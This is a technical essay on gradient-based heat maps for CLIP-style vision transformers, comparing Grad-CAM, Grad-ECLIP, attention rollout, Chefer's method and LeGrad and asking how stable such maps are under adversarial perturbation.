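# How stable gradient-based heat maps for CLIP-style vision transformers are under adversarial perturbation and across encoders

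## How CLIP scores an image against a text, and what a heat map shows

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021, and other groups have since trained many similar ones. Each model has two encoders, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for texts. Training pushes the vectors of a matching image and text towards the same direction. Engineers use CLIP models to search images by description, to classify images without training a separate classifier, and to process images in larger vision-language models.

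CLIP's score for an image and a text is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of the image produced it. Researchers use heat maps to find out. A heat map is a grid of values laid over the image, meant to show how much each part mattered to the model's output. A gradient-based heat map computes these values from the derivative of the score with respect to a quantity inside the encoder. An attacker can change the model's output, and often the heat map too, by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Some researchers take the changed map as evidence that the model now relies on a different part of the image. Whether it is good evidence depends on how CLIP computes the score and what the map measures.

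### From pixels to a match score

The image encoder in most CLIP models is a vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image classification. The encoder cuts the image into square patches. In the model ViT-B/16, B stands for the "base" size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels, so an image of 224×224 pixels becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. At the same resolution, ViT-B/32 has a 7×7 grid and ViT-L/14, the "large" size, has a 16×16 grid. The grid limits how fine a heat map over patches can be. A heat map for ViT-B/32 has 49 cells, and the smooth blobs in published figures come from interpolation.

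A patch in ViT-B/16 consists of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns them into a vector called the patch token. In front of the 196 patch tokens, the encoder puts a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches in later layers. The encoder then adds a learned position vector to each token and passes all 197 through 12 layers (ViT-L/14 has 24).

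Each layer has two steps. The first is attention, the only point at which tokens exchange information. From every token the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each by a learned linear map. For the class token, one attention "head" then computes

$$a_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{\mathrm{cls}}\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad o_{\mathrm{cls}}=\sum_i a_i v_i ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The numbers $a_i$ are the attention weights. They sum to one, and, as Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, stress, softmax makes every one of them positive, so each token takes in at least a trace of all the others. Patch tokens go through the same operation with queries of their own. ViT-B runs 12 heads in parallel, each with its own maps, and combines their outputs. The second step is a small feed-forward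 network that works on each token separately. After both steps the layer adds the result to the token instead of replacing it (a residual connection), so a token late in the network is a running sum of what every earlier layer contributed.

After the last layer the encoder takes the class token, normalises it and projects it linearly to get the image embedding $F_I$. The text encoder does the same with the vector at the end-of-text position, which gives $F_T$. The match score is the cosine of the angle between them:

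$$S=\cos(F_I,F_T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}.$$

The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of all mismatched pairs.

CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", without any training on the task, by scoring how well it matches a sentence for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog." It multiplies the scores by a learned constant, capped at 100, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. At the cap, a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as another, so small movements of the image embedding can change the predicted label. Because the prediction depends on differences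 between scores, "wolf" can overtake "dog" even if the score for "dog" stays the same. A heat map for "dog" alone may not show this change.

### The unused patch outputs

Much of the later argument depends on the fact that, in a CLIP model with a class token, the patch tokens output by the final layer do not enter the match score. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points this out and notes that the derivative of the score with respect to those outputs is therefore zero. Replacing all 196 of them with noise would not change the score. The patches still influence the score in the final layer through the keys and values that the class token draws on, which the layer computes from the patch tokens it receives.

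Training does not directly optimize the final patch vectors, so there is no strong reason to expect them to align with the text. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this alignment in *TraceCLIP*, using COCO photographs with boxes drawn around labelled objects. They compared each final patch vector with the embedding of the object's name and checked whether the best-matching patch lay inside the box. It did in 19.9% of cases for ViT-B/16 and 14.0% for ViT-L/14. On average, patches outside the box matched the name slightly better than those inside.

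They then tried a different quantity, the part of the class token's update that comes from a single patch. That such a part exists follows from attention being a sum. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) had already broken the attention contribution to the image embedding into terms for each layer, head and patch. For patch $i$ in one layer, the formula of Liu and colleagues is

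$$C_i = W_{\mathrm{proj}}\sum_h a_i^{h}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the patch token entering the layer, LN a normalisation, $W_{OV}^h$ the value and output maps of head $h$ multiplied together, and $W_{\mathrm{proj}}$ the final projection. With $C_i$ from the last layer, the best-matching patch fell inside the box in 65.7% of cases for ViT-B/16 and 68.9% for ViT-L/14. So the encoder does hold information about where the object is, and the final patch outputs are a bad place to look for it. The loss happens late. In ViT-B/16 the output of the last attention step at the patch positions still scored 48.9%, and adding it back to the incoming patch tokens brought that down to 19.2%.

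SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, works differently. It has no class token. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, keep the original SigLIP architecture, in which a pooling module forms the embedding by attention over the patch tokens. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, write the core of that step as

$$\bar z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{\mathrm{pool}}\,(W_K Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)W_V Z ,$$

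with $Z$ for the final patch tokens and $q_{\mathrm{pool}}$ for a query that the model learned once and applies to every image. Here the final patch tokens feed the score and do receive a gradient. A result about final-layer maps in a class-token model therefore can't simply carry over to SigLIP, or the other way round.

### Three things that papers call "attention"

Researchers use the term "attention map" for at least three different objects, and it matters a good deal which one a paper shows.

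The first shows the **attention weights** themselves. *DeCLIP* (2025), for instance, averages a layer's weights over its heads and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. When such a map is taken from the class token's row, it shows each patch's share of the class token's attention at that layer. The map doesn't depend on the text, so "dog" and "frisbee" produce the same map. A large weight also doesn't imply a large effect on the score, because the value vector it multiplies may point in a direction unrelated to the text.

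A **patch–text similarity map** compares each patch token with the text embedding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, define it as

$$M=\mathcal N\big(\mathcal I(\mathcal R(F_p F_t^{\top}))\big).$$

Here $F_p$ holds the projected patch vectors, one per row, and $F_t$ holds the text embedding, with each vector scaled to length one. Their product is a list of cosines. $\mathcal R$ arranges them in the grid, $\mathcal I$ interpolates to the size of the image, and $\mathcal N$ rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This last step discards the overall level, so a map still has a bright spot even when its cosines have all fallen to nearly the same value.

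A similarity map shows which patch vectors would resemble the text if each were treated as an image embedding. Li and colleagues found that in unmodified CLIP models these maps tend to favour the background over the named object, and that the stray bright spots look much the same when the text is an empty string. Several fixes exist, most of which change how the last layer produces the patch vectors. The oldest is MaskCLIP, from *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021), which drops the queries and keys of the last attention step and keeps only the values. Zohra and colleagues used similarity maps to segment the Pascal VOC photographs with a frozen ViT-B/16 and reached a mean overlap of 13.35% with standard attention in the last layer, against 45.27% when that layer compared values with values. Such changes can alter the map greatly without affecting the match score that the original CLIP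 model gives.

A **gradient-based map** works backwards from the match score $S$. It uses the derivative of $S$ with respect to token features, as in Grad-ECLIP, or attention weights, as in LeGrad (which also takes such derivatives of intermediate scores). The map estimates which patches would change the score if their contribution changed slightly. Zhao and colleagues' main argument against similarity maps is that they run forwards only and may highlight features that played no part in the prediction. That's a fair point, but a derivative describes the score only for images very close to the present one, and the range in which it holds may be small.

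### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, found by optimisation, that is meant to change the model's output or its heat map. The attacker fixes a budget in advance, usually a maximum change per pixel. With a budget of 4/255, no colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by more than 4 steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, use against CLIP. It repeats the update

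$$x_{n+1}=\Pi\big(x_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}L(x_n))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss for the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi$ the projection that pulls every pixel back inside the budget. After 100 steps of this, the CLIP model they tested classified on average 4.90% of images correctly across 16 datasets. The weakness has not gone away: Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, still start from it. An attacker who wants to disturb the map instead can replace $L$ with a measure of how much the map has changed.

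### How researchers test a heat map

Some tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map marks the pixels that change the model's output when they are removed or added. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and records how fast the model's accuracy falls. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and records how fast accuracy rises. Zhao and colleagues ran both on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, changing 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps, and subtracted the average accuracy under deletion from the average under insertion. Because the run stops at half the pixels, the deletion images always keep at least half the picture, while the insertion images never show more than half. A map with no information should therefore score below zero, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing methods. Raw attention from the last layer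 scored −0.134 and MaskCLIP scored 0.049. In a similar test, Bousselham and colleagues blank out up to 90% of the pixels, once starting with the highest-scored pixels and once with the lowest.

The other family of tests compares the map with a labelled object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the object. The segmentation test applies a threshold to the map and measures how much the bright area overlaps the object. These tests are easy to run and understand, but they rest on the assumption that the model ought to use the object. If a model recognises a fish partly by the water around it, a faithful map will mark the water and score lower. Zhao and colleagues say that localisation is not a measure of faithfulness, and their results support this. GAME, a method that combines attention weights with gradients, hit the object in 47% of images against 40% for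 MaskCLIP, but scored lower on insertion minus deletion (0.025 against 0.049).

Heat maps can do well on both kinds of test and still be unstable, because each test scores every map separately and averages the results. Neither compares an image's map with the map of the same image after a tiny change. Suppose a map peaks on a dog's head, and a perturbation too faint to see moves the peak to the tail. The pointing game counts a hit both times. The deletion score may also barely change if the model can recognise the dog from either the head or the tail, since removing pixels in two quite different orders can then produce similar curves.

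The same gap matters when researchers interpret attacks. Yu and colleagues show images whose map moves from the subject to another object or to the background, or fades, after an attack has changed the label. They call this a shift in "text-guided attention" and offer it as an explanation of why the model fails. Their map is a patch–text similarity map, made from the image features before pooling. In a class-token model, the score doesn't use those features at the final layer. They are computed from the same earlier layers as the class token, so when the map changes, what the model uses may well have changed too, but the map may also change without that.

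## Heat maps that weight token features by gradients

The derivative of the match score with respect to one patch token is a vector with as many entries as the token, 768 in ViT-B/16, but a heat map needs a single number per patch. Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP both multiply each entry of a patch's feature vector (each "channel") by a weight computed from gradients, add up the products and set negative totals to zero. They differ in which features they weight and where they take the gradient.

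### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) dates from 2017 and comes from convolutional networks. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, one per channel, and Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get that channel's weight. A transformer has no such stack, so researchers treat the patch tokens of some layer as if they formed one. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, write out several versions. With $x_{ik}$ for channel $k$ of patch token $i$ and $N$ patches, the closest to the original is

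$$\alpha_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ik}},\qquad H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k x_{ik}\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The software then arranges, enlarges and rescales the values $H_i$ as for a similarity map.

All patches share the weights $\alpha_k$, so the map doesn't show where the gradient was large. Suppose increasing a channel raises the score on the dog and lowers it by the same amount on the grass. The gradients average to zero, and the channel drops out of the map. Grad-CAM relies on each channel representing the same visual pattern wherever it occurs, and Wall and colleagues object that transformer tokens don't inherently have this property.

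In a class-token model, the match score has no gradient at the final layer's patch tokens, so the formula gives an empty map there. Wall and colleagues got nearly blank final-layer maps from a ViT-B/16 classifier, which also uses only its class token for prediction. Zhao and colleagues therefore run Grad-CAM on the output of the penultimate layer, whose patch tokens still affect the score. Grad-CAM can also be run on earlier layers, and the choice of layer affects the map.

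Some implementations include the class token in the average. Bousselham and colleagues did this for the Grad-CAM baseline in their tests, because the model compares the class token with the text, and found that it helped slightly. At the final layer, however, including the class token turns Grad-CAM into something close to a patch–text similarity map. Only the class token has a gradient there, so the patch outputs are multiplied by that gradient, which is roughly the text embedding carried back through the projection, minus a part that points along the image embedding. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), which uses Grad-CAM to study how CLIP links attributes to objects, takes activations and gradients from the final feed-forward layer of the vision encoder. In a class-token encoder, this method gives a blank map if the average covers only patches and a near-similarity map if it includes the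 class token.

The difference matters because CLIP's similarity maps tend to favour the background, and not only at the final layer. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, compared patch tokens from the second-to-last layer with the text "a photo of a …" and the object's name. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the patches on the object scored higher on average than the background in only 2.0% of images. Grad-CAM at the same layer multiplies these tokens by a different vector, so its maps need not favour the background, but it also projects all the tokens onto one direction.

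"Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" therefore refers to a family of methods. The features can come from any layer, and within it from the attention weights, the output of a single head, or any of several points before and after the feed-forward network. The gradient weights can be averaged over patches or taken from the class token. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps for one image, one label and one ViT-B/16. In their example, some maps concentrate on the dog, others on its surroundings, and a few look almost inverted.

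They also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on work that did. Another 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a code library, and 13 cited no Grad-CAM work at all. The sample is limited to a few open-access venues, but it includes 54 papers on vision-language models. When such a paper reports that Grad-CAM highlights some region for CLIP, the reader often can't tell which of the hundred maps it used.

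Zhao and colleagues' version did poorly on CLIP. The heat map's highest point lay on the labelled object in 18% of images, and the insertion-minus-deletion score was −0.074, better than raw attention but worse than MaskCLIP. They conclude that the layer outputs of a vision transformer don't suit this kind of method, though the result covers only one variant at one layer.

### Deriving Grad-ECLIP

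Grad-ECLIP takes its gradient at the class token, which does enter the score, and then works out what each patch contributed to it. The derivation starts with the last layer. Let $o^{(0)}$ be the class token's attention output in that layer and $x^{(1)}$ the class token that enters it. Because of the residual connection, Zhao and colleagues write the image embedding as

$$F_I=P\big(o^{(0)}+x^{(1)}\big)\approx P\big(o^{(0)}\big)+P\big(x^{(1)}\big),$$

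where $P$ stands for the projection into the embedding space. The token $x^{(1)}$ is itself the sum of an attention output and an earlier class token, so the same step applies again, and again, down to the class token $x^{(L)}$ at the start of a network with $L$ layers:

$$F_I\approx P\big(o^{(0)}\big)+P\big(o^{(1)}\big)+\dots+P\big(o^{(L-1)}\big)+P\big(x^{(L)}\big).$$

If the embeddings have length one, the match score is their inner product, which splits into the same terms and gives each layer a partial score.

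The next step looks at the last layer alone and approximates its partial score by a weighted sum of the channels of $o_{\mathrm{cls}}=o^{(0)}$. Zhao and colleagues pick the weights that give this sum the same slope as the true score. The solution is the gradient itself:

$$w=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{\mathrm{cls}}}.$$

Patches come in because the attention output is a sum over tokens, $o_{\mathrm{cls}}=\sum_i a_i v_i$. Substituting this gives

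$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\sum_i a_i v_{ic}=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot v_i),$$

with a separate term for every patch. The heat map keeps the positive terms:

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $\lambda_i$, the spatial weight, is so far just the attention weight $a_i$.

By the chain rule, $w\cdot v_i$ equals $\partial S/\partial a_i$, the rate at which the score would change if the class token put more attention on patch $i$ and everything else stayed fixed. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, derive this identity and check it numerically. Grad-ECLIP's first factor is thus the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights, which LeGrad and related methods use directly. The second factor measures how much attention the patch gets.

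Zhao and colleagues then change the second factor. CLIP's softmax weights are so concentrated on a few patches that a map with $\lambda_i=a_i$ looked much like the raw attention map. They replace them with the query–key scores, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j},\qquad s_i=q_{\mathrm{cls}}\cdot k_i .$$

### What the approximations can distort

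Splitting the score by layer requires $P$ to be linear. However, CLIP applies a non-linear normalisation to the class token before projecting it, and each layer has a non-linear feed-forward network, for which the derivation has no separate term. The gradient $w$ is calculated through the real operations, so it is correct for the given image. The last attention step's share of the score is less certain, because a non-linear network can respond to a combination of contributions in a way that no single contribution explains.

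A matching slope also doesn't guarantee a matching value. The cosine ignores the length of the image embedding, so its gradient is perpendicular to that embedding. If $P$ were linear, the weighted contributions of all layers and of the starting token would therefore add up to zero, whatever the match score was. So the numbers in a Grad-ECLIP map can't be portions of the score. They rank patches by how strongly they push the image embedding towards the text, relative to where it already points.

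For images, Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer, so the map doesn't show the information the class token gathered in the previous 11 layers. The patch tokens have also exchanged information in those layers, so heat on one patch may come from something visible in another. In their tests on COCO, adding more layers made the map less faithful, which they attribute to noise from the lower layers.

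Zhao and colleagues also run the last layer with one attention head instead of CLIP's 12, using a single softmax over all channels. On example images, the 12-head version marks the named object and some of its surroundings, with separate heads marking different regions. The one-head version marks mostly the object. Zhao and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but a map that leaves out the surroundings is less accurate if the original 12-head model uses them.

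Clipping sets negative values to zero, so a patch that strongly lowers the image's score for the text looks the same in the map as a patch with no influence.

### An example with four patches

An image with four patches and one attention head illustrates the effect of the spatial weights. The query–key scores, already divided by $\sqrt d$, are 6, 2, 1 and 0, and the table gives the values of $w\cdot v_i$.

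| Patch | Query–key score | $w\cdot v_i$ | Softmax weight | Heat with softmax | Rescaled weight | Heat with rescaling | Heat without spatial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.973 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With softmax weights, patch 1 has nearly all the heat. Rescaling brings out patch 2, as Zhao and colleagues intended, raising it from about 1% of patch 1's heat to about 21%. But patch 4, which has by far the largest $w\cdot v_i$, now gets no heat. Rescaling always gives the patch with the lowest query–key score a weight of exactly zero, so its content can't affect its heat. Without the spatial weights, patch 4 would be the brightest in the map.

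Patch 4 receives only 0.2% of the attention and adds almost nothing to $o_{\mathrm{cls}}$, which could justify its zero, but patch 2 also adds almost nothing and gets a visible spot. After rescaling, the map measures a mixture of what each patch contributed in the forward pass and what it could contribute if it got more attention.

According to Cui and Fan, the actual computation also scales the query and every key to length one before multiplying them, a step the formula above omits. This can change the order of the patches' scores as well as the spacing between them. In their example, the query is (1, 0) and the keys are (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414). The plain products are 0.8 and 1.414, so softmax gives the second patch more attention. After scaling, the products are 0.8 and 0.71, so the first patch gets more.

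### Deletion and insertion results

The table gives more results from Zhao and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16. The numbers are average top-1 accuracies, with the correct label as the text. CLIP Surgery, the similarity-map method from Li and colleagues' work on CLIP's explainability, modifies the encoder's architecture to get cleaner patch vectors.

| Method | Kind of map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
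|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | gradient-based | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | gradient-based | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 |
| CLIP Surgery | patch–text similarity | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| MaskCLIP | patch–text similarity | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| Grad-CAM, penultimate layer | gradient-based | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |

Grad-ECLIP's lead comes from deletion. On insertion it ties with CLIP Surgery, which scores slightly higher when the text is the label that CLIP predicted (0.373 against 0.367). Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object. Inserting those pixels first quickly makes the object recognisable, but because their values are so similar, they are deleted in a more or less arbitrary order, which leaves important parts in place for longer.

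The reported p-values for the lead in deletion and in the combined score are below 0.001. The test pairs the two methods at each of the 100 steps, and accuracy at neighbouring steps is bound to be similar, so we can infer little from the p-values about how the result would vary across images. With 50,000 images, the ranking is probably still reliable, at least for this model.

It is less clear how much the spatial weights help. On ImageNet, they raise the combined score from 0.118 to 0.137 and the share of maps whose highest point lies on the object from 84% to 89%. They help more with finding COCO images from captions, raising the combined score from 0.001 to 0.033. Without them, Grad-ECLIP would score lower on this task than MaskCLIP, a similarity map that gets 0.010.

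Cui and Fan got the opposite result on 1,000 ImageNet images. Averaged over their ten steps, deletion accuracy was 0.209 without the spatial weights and 0.228 with them, and insertion accuracy was 0.423 without and 0.388 with. Their set is much smaller and their steps are coarser. Their stated step size of 10% of the pixels also can't be right, because ten such steps would restore the whole image, yet accuracy ends at about 0.60 and the intact images give 0.71. I would trust the larger test more, but the benefit of the spatial weights isn't well established, since it changes sign between two tests on the same dataset.

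Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without Grad-ECLIP maps and 80.0% with them. The questions with maps always came second, after participants had seen examples of CLIP's scores and practised on five images, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.065.

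### Which model does the map explain?

Cui and Fan's main objection concerns the single attention head. They made the same change to the last layer of CLIP's image encoder and tested the model on 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet labels. Top-1 accuracy fell from 55.90% to 2.22%. They also scored two images against two captions. The original model gave the matching pairs 29 and 35 (cosines multiplied by 100) and the mismatched pairs 16 and 14. The modified model gave both matching pairs about 17.5 and one of the mismatched pairs 22.5, the highest score of the four. So the gradients in Grad-ECLIP come from a network that has lost nearly all of CLIP's ability to classify images. Cui and Fan conclude that Grad-ECLIP's maps explain the modified model and that it is a mistake to present them as explanations of CLIP.

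They also find it suspicious that such a poor model yields such good-looking maps. They argue that $w\cdot v_i$ marks the places where more attention would raise the score, and that the rescaled weights are too flat to correct for where the attention actually is. If so, the map shows where the model should attend. To support this, they adjusted only the last layer's attention map in the modified model, step by step, to increase the match score. In their example, the product of attention weights and gradient moved towards the object as the score rose. Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights stayed the same because they depend on the queries and keys, not on the attention map.

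The critique is a preprint by researchers with a stake in the dispute, who write that reviewers kept asking them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP. They have not yet released their code. Still, the drop in accuracy is too large to attribute to an implementation detail, and Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the switch to one head.

I think the maps can still be useful. A model with an accuracy of about 2% couldn't average 38% in the insertion test, so Zhao and colleagues must have measured accuracy on the unmodified CLIP. Cui and Fan must have done the same, because their tests start at 71%. In both cases, maps computed with the modified layer picked out pixels that the original model's accuracy depends on. The method therefore works on clean images, although the derivation doesn't explain why.

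The same assumption is much less safe for perturbed images. An attacker optimises a perturbation against the original 12-head encoder. The one-head version shares all the earlier layers but combines their output differently at the end, so the perturbation may affect it quite differently. The map could change a lot while the original class token hardly changes, or stay the same while CLIP's prediction flips. For detecting attention shifts with Grad-ECLIP, it is better to keep the 12 heads and accept a map that includes more context.

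### Later uses and alternatives

People still use Grad-ECLIP despite these problems. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) calls it state of the art and uses its maps during training to find the image region that corresponds to a phrase. Grad-ECLIP appeals partly because it is fast. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds per image for a Grad-ECLIP map, compared with 2.9 seconds for CLIP Surgery.

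SigLIP 2 needs a different version of Grad-ECLIP because it has no class token at which to take the gradient. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) weights the final patch features that enter the pooling module and takes the channel gradient at those same features. Grad-ECLIP therefore weights attention values in CLIP but final patch features in SigLIP 2, so a difference between the two models' maps may come partly from the method.

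Bilgiç et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, keep the weighting but change the text embedding. They observe that heat tends to leak onto objects whose names are close in meaning to the query. Before computing the map, they modify the embedding so that the part it shares with related concepts no longer attracts heat. This addresses a fault in the text query but leaves the approximations in the derivation unchanged.

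A more radical proposal is to abandon the single map per text. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) argues that integrated gradients, a standard method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, doesn't fit CLIP, because the match score arises from interactions between two inputs. It instead uses Integrated Jacobians, a generalisation by Möller and colleagues that scores every pair of a text token and an image patch. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) also scores such interactions, with a measure from game theory.

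Integrated gradients can be applied when the text is fixed, because the match score is then an ordinary function of the image, so the argument against the method is a little too strong. Zhao and colleagues include it among their visual comparisons. It can't, however, separate the patches that matched "dog" from those that matched "frisbee" in the same caption. Pair scores can, but a ten-token caption and a 196-patch image produce 1,960 of them, and anyone who wants a heat map must again decide how to combine them.

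## Heat maps built from the gradient of attention

Grad-ECLIP uses attention only to adjust a map of token features. Another family of methods starts from the attention matrices, because only attention moves information from the patches to the class token. The oldest of these methods uses no gradients.

### Attention rollout

A map of the class token's attention in the last layer can mislead, because the patch tokens it draws on have already exchanged information in the earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, in which row $i$ holds the weights with which token $i$ draws on every token. Rollout computes

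$$\tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\tilde A^{(L)}\tilde A^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde A^{(1)} .$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each token forward unchanged. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum, over all paths through the layers from input token $j$ to output token $i$, of the product of the weights along each path. The heat map is the class token's row of $R$, arranged in the grid. *GMAR* (2025), which adds gradients to rollout, writes the factors as $A^{(l)}+I$, without halving them. This multiplies every entry by the same constant, so the map is the same after rescaling.

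At every layer, rollout gives equal weight to the existing token and the attention output, regardless of the vectors' actual lengths. It also weights all heads equally and leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets the output as a description of how attention spreads information, not as the exact evolution of the tokens. Like a raw attention map, the result doesn't depend on the text.

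The original evidence for rollout comes from language models. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage nearly vanished on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. On CLIP, rollout gains almost nothing. In Zhao and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet, it scored −0.128, barely better than raw attention, and the highest point of its heat map lay on the object in 14% of images, compared with 12% for raw attention.

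### Chefer's method

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, object that rollout can't distinguish positive from negative contributions, so contributions that should cancel add up instead. They also object to the plain average over heads, because some heads matter more than others. Their own method, which other papers call GAE, GAME or CheferCAM, multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that weight. For CLIP the output is the match score $S$, and with $m$ heads the formula is

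$$\bar A^{(l)}=\frac1m\sum_{h=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^{(l)}_h}\odot A^{(l)}_h\right)^{+},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. An entry is large only if the weight is large and increasing it would raise the score.

The method then accumulates these matrices from the first layer to the last. It starts with $R=I$, because at the input each token contains only itself, and repeats the update

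$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(l)}R .$$

The heat map is again the class token's row of the final $R$. This matrix equals $(I+\bar A^{(L)})\cdots(I+\bar A^{(1)})$, which is rollout with gradient-weighted attention matrices in place of the raw ones. Every layer uses the gradient of the same final score.

The class token's row of this product contains terms with a single $\bar A$, terms with two multiplied together, and so on. CLIP's softmax takes a scaled score, which can be 100 times the cosine. At that scale, explaining the scaled score instead of the cosine multiplies the terms from one layer by 100 and those from two layers by 10,000. The two scores can therefore produce different maps, although they rank images identically for a given text. Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad are linear in the gradient, so their final rescaling removes the factor.

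Chefer and colleagues designed their rules mainly for models in which text and image tokens attend to each other, but CLIP's two encoders need only the rule above. The gradient helps in CLIP, where the method did far better than rollout in tests by Zhao and colleagues, though worse than MaskCLIP. They suspect it trails MaskCLIP because CLIP's attention is sparse, and the method inherits that sparsity through its second factor.

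AttentionCAM, a version of Grad-CAM, uses the same gradient more coarsely. It averages the gradient over each head's whole attention matrix to get one number per head, then sums the heads' attention maps using these numbers as weights. The gradient therefore affects only how much each head contributes, and all the spatial detail comes from the attention maps. Wall and colleagues class Grad-CAM variants that weight attention maps separately from those that weight token features. In Bousselham and colleagues' pixel-removal tests on CLIP ViT-B/16, AttentionCAM did worse than raw attention.

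### LeGrad

LeGrad drops the attention weights and uses only the gradient. Bousselham and colleagues also replace the single final score with a separate score at each layer. For layer $l$ they average the output tokens, class token included, and compare the average with the text:

$$\bar z^{\,l}=\frac1{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}z_i^{\,l},\qquad s^l=\bar z^{\,l}\cdot c .$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches and $c$ the vector for the text, carried back into the space of the tokens. The next step takes the derivative of $s^l$ with respect to each entry of that layer's attention matrices, sets negative values to zero, and averages over the heads and over the rows:

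$$\hat E^l_j=\frac{1}{m(N+1)}\sum_{h=1}^{m}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,j}}\right)^{+}.$$

The result has one value for each token $j$ that other tokens can attend to. LeGrad discards the value for the class token, averages the rest over all layers and arranges them in the grid. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

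Clipping before averaging improved results in a pixel-removal test on ViT-L/14. When the least important pixels were removed first, where higher accuracy is better, accuracy averaged 54.5% with clipping and 52.0% without it. When the most important pixels were removed first, where lower accuracy is better, it averaged 15.2% with clipping and 16.8% without it.

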